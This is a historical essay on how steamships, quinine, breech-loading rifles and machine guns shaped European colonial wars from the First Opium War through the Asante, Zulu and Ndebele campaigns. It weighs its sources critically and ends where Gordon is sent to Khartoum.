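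Europeans had no dependable advantage in battle over the large Asian powers before about 1750. The Ottomans could still besiege Vienna in 1683. According to HistoryNet, only the greatest European commanders, with their full armies, could have hoped to win the largest Japanese battles of 1575 and 1600. By the end of the eighteenth century, Europeans had a clear advantage that did not depend on steam. Napoleon's infantry routed the cavalry of Egypt's Mamluk rulers near Cairo in 1798, with about thirty French soldiers killed. The British navy then cut the French off from home, and they surrendered and left in 1801.

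European power usually stopped near the coast. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) conclude that the artillery fortress was the only European military asset that worked everywhere, and ships could supply it as long as it stood by the sea. In 1568 the Portuguese fort at Malacca, in what is now Malaysia, held out against a force ten times as large. On the Gold Coast of West Africa, Europeans paid rent to local rulers for the land their forts stood on. The great inland conquests depended on special conditions, such as disease and local allies in Mexico and Peru, or a sparse population in Siberia. In India they depended on Indian taxes, soldiers and bullocks.

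The East India Company first used a steamer in war in 1824, against Burma. The *Diana*, a small paddle steamer built in Calcutta, towed sailing ships up the Irrawaddy River and ran down Burmese war boats when their rowers tired.

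## The steamer Nemesis and the First Opium War, 1839–1842

The *Diana* had been most useful in Burma as a tug. Sixteen years later the East India Company sent the *Nemesis* to China, a steamer that could fight as well as tow. The *Nemesis* has been a standard example of industry producing military power ever since, though its fame is only partly deserved.

The war began over the opium trade, which the Chinese government had banned. In 1839 an imperial commissioner, Lin Zexu, confined the foreign merchants at Guangzhou until they handed over their opium, which he then destroyed. Britain sent a squadron to demand compensation. In June 1840 it consisted of six Royal Navy sailing vessels, two Company steamers and 26 transports and storeships, according to *Anglo-Chinese War ("Opium war") of 1838*. The squadron blockaded the river below Guangzhou and captured the island of Zhoushan, but the emperor's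 envoys drew out the negotiations for the rest of the year.

The fullest account of the ship is *Narrative of the Voyages and Services of the Nemesis* (1844). William Bernard wrote it from the notes of William Hall, the ship's captain, so neither man had any reason to play down the ship's part in the war. They wrote in the first edition that no iron steamer had crossed the equator before the Nemesis, but in the second edition (1845) they claimed only that none had rounded the Cape of Good Hope.

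### The ship and its builders

The *Nemesis* needed six feet of water when fully loaded and usually little more than five in service, while a battleship of the time needed more than twenty feet and a favorable wind. John Laird's yard at Birkenhead, near Liverpool, built it with an iron hull 184 feet long and 29 feet wide with an almost flat bottom. Two 60-horsepower engines turned its paddle wheels and drove it at seven or eight knots without wind.

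Because a flat-bottomed ship slides sideways when it sails across the wind, Laird fitted two wooden keels that the crew could lower five feet below the hull at sea and wind up in a river. He also fitted an extension to the rudder that worked the same way. Iron walls divided the hull into seven watertight compartments, so a hole in one would not sink the ship. A 32-pounder gun stood on a pivot at each end. Most of a sailing warship's guns fired through its sides, and the captain had to turn the whole ship to aim them. A pivot gun could fire ahead while the ship steamed up a narrow channel.

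The Secret Committee of the East India Company's directors ordered six iron steamers of this kind. Thomas Love Peacock, a Company official, helped push the project through. The *Nemesis* sailed as a private armed ship, officially bound for the Russian port of Odessa, though few people believed this. The *Hampshire Telegraph*, quoted by the Victorian Web, guessed that the ship was meant for China, where "for the purpose of smuggling opium she is admirably adapted." Royal Museums Greenwich instead describes the *Nemesis* as Laird's own experiment and Hall as his private employee, though that may only be how the Company wanted things to look.

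Another of the six ships, the somewhat smaller *Pluto*, cost £40,315. Even the small Qing military budget could easily have covered a few such ships. But China lacked the machine tools to build their engines, whose cylinders had to be round and equally wide from end to end to keep steam from leaking past the pistons. The hull also required rolled iron plates and workers who could rivet them. Around Liverpool, all of this was already in place for civilian customers, and Laird's men launched the ship within three months of laying the keel plate.

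### A difficult voyage

On its second night out of Liverpool, the *Nemesis* hit a rock off Cornwall. The iron hull had pulled the compass needle away from north. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, had worked out how to cancel this effect with magnets and pieces of iron placed near the compass, but the men who fitted them at Liverpool worked without his supervision and never got them quite right. The ship's watertight compartments probably saved it. Jennings, reviewing Adrian Marshall's 2016 book about the *Nemesis*, points out that Chinese shipbuilders had developed such compartments more than five hundred years earlier. He also rejects the claim in the book's subtitle that the *Nemesis* was the first iron warship.

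The *Nemesis* burned about eleven tons of coal a day and carried enough for twelve days, so Hall crossed most of the Atlantic under sail. On the island of Príncipe, off West Africa, he took on seventy tons of firewood that African workers had cut for the navy's patrol ships. Barnacles covered the iron hull, which had no copper sheathing to keep them off. In a storm off southeastern Africa the hull began to split in two, and the crew spent twelve days repairing it on a beach in what is now Mozambique. The ship reached China late in 1840, about eight months after leaving England.

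### Chuenpi and the Broadway

By January 1841 the talks had stalled, and the British attacked the outermost forts on the river to Guangzhou. On 7 January about 1,460 men, almost half of them Indian soldiers, landed below the fort at Chuenpi and dragged guns onto a ridge overlooking the Chinese camp. The *Nemesis* and another steamer, the *Queen*, shelled the hilltop fort. Within twenty-five minutes a British major and two marines had climbed in and raised their flag. Three sailing warships bombarded the lower fort from close range. Across the river, four more breached the fort at Tycocktow without help from steamers.

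The *Nemesis* was most useful in the bay behind Chuenpi, where fifteen war junks lay in about five feet of water. Their admiral, Guan Tianpei, seems to have expected that only rowing boats could reach them, and his crews had hung fishing nets to drop on the boats. The steamer came within easy range, and its first rocket set off the powder in one of the largest junks, killing everyone on board. Most of the other crews fled. The British burned eleven junks in the bay, and Hall then steamed three miles up a small river and seized two more.

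The British took or destroyed 173 guns that day, 82 of them on the junks. They had 38 men wounded and nobody killed, while several hundred Chinese were killed or wounded. Some of the Chinese dead had burned, because Chinese soldiers carried loose gunpowder at their belts and a lighted match for their guns.

On 26 February the British captured the main forts farther upriver, using three battleships and a battery of howitzers, short guns that throw shells in a high arc. Guan died in the fighting. At three in the morning on 13 March, Hall set out in the *Nemesis* with only three boats from other warships in tow. He took the steamer into the Broadway, a network of shallow channels between Macao and the river below Guangzhou that no European ship had ever been through.

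The attack on each fort went much the same way. The steamer fired on the fort, where possible from an angle the fort's guns could not cover, while the boats landed marines and sailors to attack from the side. Most garrisons left before the landing party arrived. At the third fort the defenders had driven stakes across the river, leaving a gap for nine war junks to pass. Hall let the tide carry his ship through the same gap, and seven of the junks ran aground. That afternoon the *Nemesis* steamed through the middle of a large trading town while people watched from the rooftops.

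The next day a barrier twenty feet thick, made of two rows of piles with sunken junks full of stones between them, held the ship up for four hours. Villagers helped the sailors pull it apart. Hall had several ways of using steam power to clear such barriers. If the piles were lightly driven, the crew tied one long rope to ten or twelve of them, leaving some slack between each pile and the next, and ran the engines full speed astern. The rope then jerked the piles out one at a time, with the ship's whole momentum behind each pull.

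In three days the British had three men wounded. Bernard and Hall put the results at 115 guns, nine war junks and six batteries, but the guns they list place by place add up to only about 105. They also describe the ship squeezing through a 22-foot opening, although they give the ship's width as 29 feet. These slips don't change the outcome, but they are a reason to treat the book's totals with some care.

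The expedition captured no territory, since the landing parties burned each fort and moved on. Even the Nemesis could not get through the shallow upper part of the passage and had to turn into a side channel. In May the British could have taken Guangzhou, but they accepted six million dollars to spare it. The emperor later called the payment a very small matter. He had lost a series of battles at the far end of his empire and still saw no need to give in.

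### The Yangzi campaign

In 1842 the British chose a target that mattered more to the court, the city of Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crossed the Yangzi. The canal carried grain and taxes from the rich provinces of the lower Yangzi to Beijing. To reach Zhenjiang, a fleet had to sail far inland against the current, in a channel that British officers had only partly surveyed.

On 16 June the fleet attacked Wusong, near the river's mouth, where the Chinese had 175 guns. Steamers towed all but one of the sailing warships into position, each steamer tied alongside the ship it was moving. The 72-gun *Cornwallis* and the 42-gun *Blonde* bombarded the main batteries while smaller ships went up a side river. The Chinese gunners shot well and repeatedly hit the *Nemesis* and the ship it was towing. But the British had only two men killed and 25 wounded, and they took Shanghai three days later with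 little fighting.

More than seventy vessels, ten of them steamers, started up the Yangzi on 6 July. The current ran at three and a half to four miles an hour beyond the reach of the tide. Almost every ship ran aground at some point, usually on soft mud, and sometimes two or three steamers had to pull together to free one. A Manchu general had wanted to block the river with stakes and sunken junks. The local viceroy overruled him, thinking the current and sandbanks would be defense enough.

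Steam contributed little to the assault on Zhenjiang. On 21 July almost 7,000 troops attacked the city, climbing the walls on ladders and blowing in a gate with bags of gunpowder, and only one steamer fired into it. Seamen took boats up the canal below the city, but the one gun they could use would not point high enough to hit men on a forty-foot wall. More than two dozen of them were wounded in about ten minutes. The Manchu garrison fought hand to hand, and many of the men killed their families and then themselves rather than surrender. The British had 168 casualties, more than in any earlier battle of the war, and sunstroke caused half of the army's 34 deaths.

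The year's grain for Beijing had already crossed the river when the blockade of the canal began. Hall and Bernard report from captured documents that officials had foreseen the danger and hurried the grain junks across by 26 June, ten days before the fleet left Wusong. The warships stopped all other traffic, including some 700 trading junks within a few days, and a long blockade would also have threatened the next year's grain. Hall and Bernard believed that the loss of Zhenjiang and the halt in trade together convinced the court to make peace. This is plausible, but they knew the court's thinking only from intercepted papers.

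By August the fleet was at Nanjing, with the *Cornwallis* a thousand yards from the walls. Sir Hugh Gough, the British general, had only about 3,400 men to attack with, and cholera and fever were spreading through the ships. Hall and Bernard thought that was enough men to take the city but very few to hold it. Gough did not have to attack, because on 29 August the Qing negotiators signed a treaty that gave Britain Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and promised 21 million dollars.

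### Steam, shells and planning

By the end of the war Britain had 48 naval vessels on the Chinese coast, including troop, hospital and supply ships. Fourteen were steamers, and only five of those had iron hulls. The *Nemesis* carried two heavy guns, while the sailing ship *Cornwallis* carried 72 guns. Sailing ships did most of the bombarding in nearly every large action.

The steamers were most valuable for extending the reach of the rest of the fleet. A sailing battleship could destroy almost any fort it could reach, and a steamer's help let it reach many more. Even Hall and Bernard, who praise the *Nemesis* throughout, write increasingly about its towing rather than its guns in the Yangzi chapters. They doubted that the whole fleet could have reached Nanjing without steam. In terms of the five links, steam affected transport more than weapons. If the *Nemesis* had sunk off Cornwall, the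 other steamers could probably still have taken the fleet up the Yangzi, but the Broadway expedition would have been much harder.

Tonio Andrade, who dates China's military lag to the century before the war, also gives much of the credit to British artillery: explosive shells, howitzers, and the science of ballistics, which describes how shot flies. An English mathematician, Benjamin Robins, had put this science on a new footing in 1742 by measuring how fast bullets travel. He fired them into a heavy hanging block and noted how far it swung. If a bullet of mass m sticks in a block of mass M and the block rises by a height h, the bullet's speed was:

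v = ((M + m) ÷ m) × √(2gh)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. A bullet weighing a twelfth of a pound that lifts a 56-pound block by 1.2 inches must have been moving at about 1,700 feet per second. Robins repeated the test at different distances to measure how quickly air slowed a bullet, and found that the effect was far greater than earlier writers had assumed. Gunners who knew a shell's speed could choose the right charge and angle, and cut the fuse so that the shell burst on arrival.

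At Chuenpi the shells burst inside the fort, and Bernard and Hall report that the defenders had never met such weapons. Chinese armies had thrown iron bombs in the thirteenth century, but these were not shells fired from long-range guns. The shells' effect at Chuenpi is hard to judge because infantry were storming the position at the same time. Shells were not a product of steam power, since sailing ships and guns on land could fire them too, and Robins did his experiments before Britain had many factories. If Andrade is right, part of Britain's advantage in 1841 came from the older European tradition of military improvement.

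Jennings adds planning to the list. The Royal Navy, the British army and the Company's forces worked closely together, while the Chinese side was disorganized. The Yangzi campaign supports his point. Bringing some seventy ships and several thousand soldiers to the right place required surveyors, buoys and a strict order of sailing as well as engines.

### Early Chinese copies

Chinese officials began trying to match British ships during the war. They bought an English merchant ship, the *Cambridge*, and armed it, but the British captured it early in 1841 and blew it up. At Wusong in 1842, the British found five new warships, each commanded by a high-ranking mandarin and fitted with four wooden paddle wheels. Men below deck turned the wheels by pushing the bars of a capstan, an upright drum. Chinese shipbuilders had made muscle-powered paddle boats for centuries, and officials had revived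 the design to meet the new threat.

These boats made about three and a half knots, hardly faster than the Yangzi's current. The power needed to drive a hull rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so reaching the seven or eight knots of the *Nemesis* would have taken about ten times the power. A man can sustain perhaps a tenth of a horsepower, so matching the steamer's engines would have required some 1,200 men at the capstan, on a ship with a crew of about ninety.

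China had plenty of coal for steamers but had difficulty making the engines. British crews found coal on sale in almost every Chinese town they visited, and the *Nemesis* refilled its bunkers from captured coal junks on the Yangzi. In 1842 Pan Shirong, a wealthy resident of Guangzhou, hired craftsmen to build a small steamer, but it ran badly. Officials there reported that Chinese workmen did not understand the machinery, and suggested hiring foreign mechanics from Macao or buying finished ships. The war was over by then, and the emperor told them to do neither. Chinese arsenals did not produce working steamships until the 1860s.

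## Quinine and breech-loading rifles, 1850–1890

In 1832 Macgregor Laird, whose brother John later built the *Nemesis*, took two steamers up the Niger to trade. The ships could reach the African interior, but no one yet knew how to keep Europeans alive there, and 83 percent of the Europeans on the expedition died, most of them from fever.

Europeans also had no great advantage in small arms, because West African armies had bought muskets from European traders for generations, and these were not much worse than the ones European soldiers carried. Britain met both problems in its wars with Asante, a kingdom in what is now Ghana. In 1824 an Asante army destroyed a small British force and killed the governor who led it. Forty years later a British expedition camped at the edge of Asante territory and lost so many men to disease that it withdrew without a battle. Yet in 1874 a British army marched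 to the Asante capital and burned it, and only 18 British soldiers died in combat.

### Death rates on the West African coast

*The White Man's Grave* (Curtin, 1961) gives the army's figures for European troops in West Africa from 1819 to 1836. In an average year, 483 of every 1,000 enlisted men and 209 of every 1,000 officers died. In the late eighteenth century, between 300 and 700 of every 1,000 newcomers had died within a year of arriving, while those who survived that year died at a rate of 80 to 120 per 1,000.

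Malaria was the main killer. Mosquitoes in West Africa carry its deadliest form, and hardly anyone could spend a year there without an infective bite. Africans caught the disease as small children, and many died. The survivors had a partial immunity that lasted as long as mosquitoes kept reinfecting them. Yellow fever epidemics came every five to ten years.

Doctors made things worse. They commonly took 20 to 50 ounces of blood at the start of a fever, and sometimes more than 100 ounces in all, out of about 180 in the body. Malaria already causes anemia, and bleeding made it worse. Doctors also gave calomel, a mercury compound that dehydrated the patient. Curtin thinks the two treatments together, at their most extreme, could have killed a healthy person.

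A better treatment already existed. In 1768 the British doctor James Lind had recommended regular doses of cinchona bark in wine. But doctors did not clearly distinguish malaria from yellow fever, which the bark does not treat. From the 1790s, its failures in yellow fever epidemics turned many of them against it. In 1820 two French chemists, Pierre-Joseph Pelletier and Joseph Caventou, isolated quinine from the bark, and British firms were selling it by 1827.

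### The Niger expeditions

In 1841 the British government sent three steamers up the Niger to encourage trade that might replace the slave trade. The planners blamed fever on bad air from swamps, so they fitted the ships with chemical air filters and told the captains to hurry through the delta. Of 145 Europeans, 130 caught fever, according to *Monthly Summary*, a digest in a medical journal of the time. Curtin puts the deaths at 35 percent. According to an 1843 review of the senior surgeon's book, *Medical History of the Expedition to the Niger during the Years 1841-2*, he steered one ship down the river while the expedition's geologist worked the engine.

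Thomson, acting surgeon on another of the ships, wrote to *The Lancet* in 1846 that quinine had helped his patients and would have helped more in doses larger than the two or three grains he gave. In later trials he found that full protection required six to ten grains a day, or roughly half a gram. He took the drug himself and had no fever in Africa, though he was often ashore. When he stopped taking it in England, he developed malaria, which suggests that the quinine had been suppressing an existing infection.

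William Baikie, another naval surgeon, took the steamer *Pleiad* up the Niger and its tributary the Benue in 1854, with orders to give quinine regularly. He went farther than any European had gone before, and nobody died. The *Pleiad* carried only about a dozen Europeans, but if each had run the 35 percent risk of death of 1841, the chance of all twelve surviving would have been 0.65¹², or less than one in a hundred. Baikie at first gave more credit to his choice of season, but most readers credited the quinine. They included the missionary and explorer David Livingstone, who bought huge quantities of it after reading Baikie's journals, according to *Inside Doctor Livingstone*.

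Judging by the navy's figures, quinine was only one reason that deaths fell among its crews off West Africa. In the squadron that patrolled the coast against slave traders, deaths from all causes fell from 58 per 1,000 a year in 1840–42 to 27 in 1846–48, and the rate was still 27 in 1858–67. The navy adopted quinine as its standard preventive only after a report by the naval doctor Alexander Bryson in 1847, so most of the fall probably came from other changes. Naval doctors in Africa had largely given up heavy bleeding, and captains had learned to anchor at least a mile from shore, out of range of the mosquitoes, although nobody yet knew that mosquitoes carried malaria.

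Death rates on land stayed higher but also fell. Between 1881 and 1897, 76 of every 1,000 European officials on the Gold Coast died each year, and 53 of every 1,000 in Lagos. These rates were 64 to 75 percent lower than those of officers in 1819–36. Officers are a fairer comparison than enlisted men, who lived in worse conditions.

### Plantations and factories

Until the 1850s all cinchona bark came from wild trees in the Andes. Justus Hasskarl, a German botanist working for the Dutch, took seeds and plants to Java between 1852 and 1854, and a British expedition under Clements Markham later did the same for India and Ceylon. The trees grew well, but PROSEA, a reference work on the plants of Southeast Asia, notes that their bark contained too little quinine to make them worth growing. By 1862 the Dutch had more than a million trees of a species that produced almost no quinine. They succeeded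 with seeds from Bolivia that Charles Ledger, an English trader, obtained in 1864 and offered first to the British government, which turned them down.

The quality of the bark made a large difference to supply. At eight grains a day, 1,000 men need about 190 kilograms of quinine a year. Producing that much takes 9.5 tonnes of bark containing 2 percent quinine, but only about 2.4 tonnes at 8 percent, a level that bark from Ledger's trees could reach.

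Manufacturers extracted the drug by grinding the bark and mixing it with lime, which freed the quinine from the plant's acids. They dissolved the quinine in alcohol or oil, drew it out again with dilute sulfuric acid, and let it crystallize. Any good chemistry textbook described the method, but making quinine cheaply on a large scale was much harder. *Beating About the Bush* (Deb Roy, 2017) describes how a few European firms, including Howards of London, the leading one in Britain, kept their processes secret. The government of India had its own factories beside its plantations from the late 1860s, but its officials did not claim to have made cheap, pure quinine until 1889. They often asked Howards to judge the factories' products, although the firm stood to lose business if the factories succeeded.

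The plantations came too late to help Baikie and probably did little for the Asante campaign. They mattered more from the 1880s, when more Europeans were living in the tropics and many needed the drug every day.

### Conquest without much quinine

French expansion in Africa is evidence against the claim that quinine opened the continent to conquest. William Cohen (1983), in *Malaria and French Imperialism*, found that the French used surprisingly little quinine even into the twentieth century. Many French soldiers died, 280 per 1,000 on one expedition in the western Sudan, but the empire kept growing. French commanders increasingly used African soldiers from areas they had already conquered, so fewer Europeans were exposed to the diseases.

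Cohen argues that conquest lowered the death rate because colonial governments could then build better housing and communications. In Algeria, the rate for French troops fell from 77 per 1,000 in 1837–47 to 11 in 1892, but medicine also improved over those fifty years, so that comparison is weak evidence. Madagascar is a better test. Disease killed 300 of every 1,000 men in the French invasion force of 1895, but two years later the rate for troops in barracks there was 30. No medical discovery came quickly enough to explain that drop, but the soldiers had stopped marching and digging and had moved into proper quarters.

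Curtin came to a similar view. In 1961 he called the medical reforms of the 1840s "an important permissive factor" in the later history of tropical Africa. But in *Disease and empire* (1998), he found that European soldiers' death rates fell by nearly 90 percent between about 1815 and 1914, mainly in barracks. On campaign in the tropics, disease killed soldiers at rates as high as ever. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Disease and Empire by Philip D. Curtin (Book Review)*, he concludes that tropical medicine gained far more from the conquest of Africa than it contributed.

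A government could therefore win a war in Africa without quinine if it accepted heavy losses or recruited Africans to fight. Quinine probably mattered more for the officials, traders and missionaries who stayed for years, and so more for controlling territory than for taking it.

### From the musket to the magazine rifle

In the 1830s, British soldiers still carried a musket similar to the one their predecessors had used at Blenheim in 1704, according to *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of Headrick's 1979 article. Infantry weapons changed more over the next fifty years than in the previous two hundred.

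The percussion cap came first. It was a small copper cup of explosive that went off when the hammer hit it. A flintlock made its spark in the open, so wind or rain could stop it from firing. In British trials in 1834, flintlocks misfired about once in six or seven shots and percussion muskets about once in 166. During a rainstorm near Guangzhou in the First Opium War, angry villagers surrounded a company of Indian soldiers who could not fire their wet flintlocks. Marines with percussion muskets rescued them.

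Rifling, a set of spiral grooves inside the barrel, spins the bullet and keeps it on course. Rifles had existed for centuries, but they were slow to load because the bullet had to fit tightly. In the late 1840s a French officer, Claude-Étienne Minié, designed a bullet that slid loosely down the barrel and had a hollow base, which expanded into the grooves when the powder exploded. Ordinary infantry could now hit a man at about 300 yards instead of less than 100, and still load as fast as they had with smoothbore muskets.

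Loading from the rear was faster, but hot gas tended to escape through the opening. The Prussian needle gun of the 1840s leaked badly because its cartridge was made of paper. Metal cartridges solved the problem with a brass case that held the cap, powder and bullet. The case swelled to seal the breech during firing, then shrank enough for the soldier to pull it out. Britain's first standard rifle of this kind, the Snider of 1866, was an existing muzzle-loader with its breech cut open and a hinged block added. The Martini-Henry, adopted in 1871, was a new design with a longer range.

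Both rifles held one cartridge at a time. In the 1880s armies began to adopt magazines, which fed in eight or so cartridges one after another. In 1884 the French chemist Paul Vieille developed a smokeless powder with about three times the power of the same weight of black powder. The new powder let armies use smaller, faster bullets, which flew flatter and made it easier to hit a target at an uncertain distance. It also left no cloud of smoke to show where a soldier was firing from.

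These are rough figures for trained soldiers:

| Weapon | In use from | Shots per minute | Useful range (yards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothbore musket | about 1700 | 2–3 | under 100 |
| Enfield muzzle-loading rifle | 1853 | 2–3 | 300 |
| Snider breech-loader | 1866 | 8–10 | 300 |
| Martini-Henry breech-loader | 1871 | 10–12 | 400 |
| Lee-Metford magazine rifle | 1888 | 15–20 | 600 |

The number of shots a soldier can fire at a charging attacker is his rate of fire multiplied by the time the attacker is in range. A man running at 200 yards a minute covers the last 100 yards to a line of musketeers in half a minute, and each of them has time for one or two shots. Against soldiers with Martini-Henry rifles, he is in range for 400 yards, or two minutes, and each soldier can fire about twenty times. At ten shots a minute, however, a soldier uses up a normal supply of 70 cartridges in seven minutes.

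### Why African smiths could not copy the new rifles

A musket was easy to keep in use without a factory. Its owner could load it with lead, scrap iron or small stones, and local smiths could replace a spring or mend a lock. People in many parts of Africa also made their own gunpowder.

A breech-loader was useless without its own cartridges, which were hard to make by hand. Factories pressed or rolled thin brass into cases that had to fit the chamber closely, because a case that was too wide would not go in and one that was too narrow could split or jam. The cap needed a precise dose of a dangerous explosive. The rifle's parts also had to fit closely, and its barrel needed strong, even steel that a charcoal forge could not reliably produce. In the 1850s, Britain's factory at Enfield installed American machine tools that cut parts accurately enough to fit any rifle of the same model.

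A few African smiths made working copies of breech-loading rifles. The West African ruler Samori Touré had several hundred smiths, who by one estimate produced about a dozen rifles a week and 200 to 300 cartridges a day. One soldier with a breech-loader could fire a day's output of cartridges in half an hour. African armies could also buy or capture modern rifles, but they had to keep finding ammunition.

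### The Asante campaign of 1873–74

Asante forces invaded the British protectorate on the Gold Coast in 1873. The British government sent Sir Garnet Wolseley, who planned a short campaign in the healthier months from December to February. He accepted instructions not to land British troops until everything was ready. When their ships arrived early, in mid-December, he sent them back to sea until the end of the year. Meanwhile, engineers and African laborers built a 74-mile path to the River Pra, with eight camps, two hospitals and 237 bridges (Spiers, 2013, *The Victorian soldier in Africa*). The campaign cost less than £800,000.

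Wolseley ordered every soldier to take quinine and all drinking water to be boiled and filtered. Disease still killed more of his men than the Asante did, according to Hampshire Archives Trust's *Hampshire Men Lost on The Gold Coast*. The campaign owed much of its good health record to its speed, as the main British units were ashore for about eight weeks. Even at the 1819–36 rate of 483 deaths per 1,000 men a year, only about 75 per 1,000 would have died in that time. Some of the men who caught malaria also did not fall ill until they were on the way home.

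Beyond the coast, porters carried everything on their heads. Thousands of Fante, the coastal people whom Britain was supposed to protect, carried food and ammunition in loads of 50 or 60 pounds, and many deserted. Wolseley then used soldiers of the West India regiments as carriers. The West India Committee (2021) notes that these soldiers' work helped make the campaign a model for using white troops in places with dangerous diseases.

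On 31 January 1874 about 2,200 of Wolseley's men attacked the main Asante army at Amoafo. Nobody could see more than 50 yards in the forest, so the Snider's long range was of little use, but its rate of fire and the force of its bullets still mattered. Most Asante soldiers had flintlocks loaded with scraps of lead, rusty iron and stones. They hit about a quarter of the leading regiment, the Black Watch, but killed only two men outright, and nine more later died of their wounds. A private in the regiment thought that a better-armed enemy would have killed many more. The fight lasted more than four hours, and British field guns helped to decide it. British engineers claimed to have buried 3,010 Asante the next day, but that number is hard to believe because the party was small and the forest was thick.

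Wolseley entered the capital, Kumasi, on 4 February. The king had left, the rains were starting, and the army was short of supplies. Two days later the British burned the city and marched back to the coast. Asante envoys accepted peace terms during the march, and the kingdom fell into civil war over the following years. Britain had won the war but did not control Asante, and it did not occupy Kumasi until 1896.

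### Isandlwana and Rorke's Drift

In January 1879 Lord Chelmsford invaded the Zulu kingdom in southern Africa with almost 18,000 men, about half of them African. His British infantry carried the Martini-Henry, a breech-loading rifle. Most Zulu fought with stabbing spears, though many also had old muskets.

At dawn on 22 January, Chelmsford took about half of his central column out of its camp at Isandlwana to look for the Zulu army. While he was away, about 20,000 Zulu attacked the camp. Fewer than 500 of its nearly 1,800 defenders survived. The defenders had not dug trenches, because the ground was stony, or drawn their wagons into a defensive circle, which took time and skill and seemed unnecessary for a temporary camp. The troops fought in a thin line in front of tents that stretched for half a mile. Their fire killed many Zulu and stopped the center of the attack for a time, but the Zulu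 wings came around both ends of the line. Historians still argue over whether the companies farthest from the ammunition wagons ran short of cartridges.

That afternoon a Zulu reserve of about 4,000 men attacked the supply post at Rorke's Drift, some ten miles away. About 140 men held it, 35 of them sick. They had a little over an hour's warning and used it to build a wall of maize bags and biscuit boxes. The Zulu set fire to the hospital and fought hand to hand across the wall until well into the night, then withdrew. Seventeen of the defenders died, and one contemporary account gives a count of 370 Zulu bodies. The defenders fired about 20,000 rounds, more than fifty for each body found.

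The defenders at Isandlwana faced odds of about eleven to one, and those at Rorke's Drift, armed with the same rifle, faced almost thirty to one. The force at Rorke's Drift was smaller, but it had some cover and held a short line that the Zulu could not get around.

The battle of Khambula in March is an even closer comparison. About 2,000 British and colonial troops faced another Zulu army of some 20,000, but this time they fought from behind trenches and a circle of wagons, and they won easily. Some of the Zulu shot well with Martini-Henrys captured at Isandlwana, but they could not replace the cartridges they used.

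Isandlwana delayed the conquest by less than six months. Britain sent thousands more troops, and in July Chelmsford defeated the Zulu army outside the capital, Ulundi.

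## Railways, the Maxim gun and the battle of Omdurman, 1884–1898

Chelmsford had two Gatling guns at Ulundi, and they jammed several times. His infantry, standing in a hollow square with Martini-Henry rifles, still broke the Zulu attack. Yet by the end of the century, many people in Britain credited machine guns with winning them Africa. The writer Hilaire Belloc mocked this attitude in 1898, in a couplet spoken by a comic adventurer: "Whatever happens, we have got / The Maxim Gun, and they have not."

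At the battle of Omdurman, fought in Sudan in September 1898, an army with 44 Maxims killed about 10,000 men and lost 48. The battle is the strongest evidence for the belief, but the Maxims supplied only a modest share of the army's fire, and the campaign's largest expense was a railway.

### From the Gatling to the Maxim

A Gatling gun has a ring of six to ten barrels. The gunner turns a crank to rotate the ring, and each barrel in turn takes a cartridge from a magazine on top, fires it and throws out the empty case. The rate of fire depends on how fast and smoothly he cranks, and the motion can spoil his aim. British Gatlings of the 1870s often jammed because their soft rolled-brass cases tore apart as the gun pulled them out.

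In 1884 Hiram Maxim, an American living in London, built a machine gun that used its own recoil, instead of a hand crank, to reload and fire. A jointed arm locks the breech block against the back of the gun's single barrel. When a shot goes off, the barrel and block slide back together for about an inch. The arm then folds at its joint, and the block keeps moving after the barrel has stopped, pulling the empty case out of the barrel and a fresh cartridge out of a canvas belt. A spring drives everything forward again and the next shot goes off. The cycle repeats for as long as the gunner presses the trigger.

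The Maxim fired about 600 rounds a minute, so a belt of 250 lasted 25 seconds. Firing at that rate would soon have ruined a bare barrel, so a jacket holding about seven pints of water surrounded it. The water began to boil after a minute or so of continuous fire, and roughly a pint and a half then boiled away for every thousand rounds.

A trained infantryman with a modern rifle could fire perhaps ten aimed shots a minute, so one Maxim at full speed fired as many bullets as sixty riflemen. This comparison overstates the Maxim's advantage, because gunners normally fired in bursts, and several bullets from a burst might hit the same man or the same patch of ground.

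### The fight at the Shangani River

The British had used a Maxim in Sierra Leone in 1887, but much of the gun's reputation comes from a fight beside the Shangani River, in what is now Zimbabwe, on 25 October 1893. Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company had invaded the Ndebele kingdom. The officers' reports, reprinted in Zimbabwe Field Guide's *The Battle of Shangani*, describe a company force of about 670 white volunteers and 1,000 Shona allies, with five Maxims, two older machine guns and three small cannon. In a popular version of the story, just fifty soldiers with four Maxims held off 5,000 warriors.

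The Company's men had drawn up their wagons in two linked defensive enclosures, or laagers. The Ndebele planned to creep up at about ten in the evening and rush them with spears, but signal rockets unnerved them and they put off the attack. Just before four in the morning, some of the Shona went to fetch water, walked into the waiting warriors and gave the alarm. Most of the Ndebele then fired from the edge of the bush, 300 to 500 yards away. After dawn, 200 to 300 men of one of the best Ndebele regiments walked calmly down a slope towards the wagons. The officers took them for allies until they sat down and began to shoot. Two or three Maxims and about 200 rifles drove them back, and by half past eight the fight was over.

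Major Patrick Forbes, who commanded the force, recorded that its rifles, its Maxims and one of its older machine guns fired 3,645 rounds in total. The five Maxims alone could have fired that many in little more than a minute. Another officer, Sir John Willoughby, thought 200 to 300 Ndebele dead was a low estimate, and 500 to 600 killed and wounded a fair one. The cannon caused some of these losses, and one small shell killed twelve men. One white volunteer died. Maxim fire also hit some of the Shona as they ran for the wagons in the dark, though witnesses disagree whether it killed fewer than ten or as many as forty.

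A week later the Ndebele attacked another laager, at Bembesi, and again lost heavily. One veteran quoted in Zimbabwe Field Guide remembered the Maxim leaving the dead and wounded in heaps, but added that the white men "were shooting with rifles too." In these recollections, King Lobengula told the survivors that they should have attacked the columns on the march.

That December, Forbes pursued the king with only two Maxims and little ammunition, according to Zimbabwe Field Guide's *Forbes’ retreat down the Shangani river in December 1893*. A patrol of 34 men crossed the Shangani ahead of him without a Maxim, and the Ndebele surrounded and killed them all. At the end of 1895, the Company's administrator, Leander Starr Jameson, led a badly planned raid into the Transvaal. Boer riflemen trapped his force within days despite its machine guns, and he handed over six Maxims when he surrendered,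 by the South African Military History Society's count.

Over the whole war of 1893, about forty Africans died for every white person, according to Oriel College's *Cecil Rhodes, racial segregation in the Cape Colony and violence in Zimbabwe*. In the risings of 1896–97, when many Africans took shelter in caves, the ratio fell to between twenty and thirty to one.

### Too late for Gordon

The main obstacle in Sudan was distance. Egypt had conquered the country in the 1820s with muskets and cannon and, according to Churchill's *The River War* (1902), very little fighting. In 1881 a religious leader, Muhammad Ahmad, declared himself the Mahdi, or "guided one", and began a revolt. Britain, which had since occupied Egypt, sent General Charles Gordon to Khartoum in early 1884 to evacuate the Egyptian garrisons.

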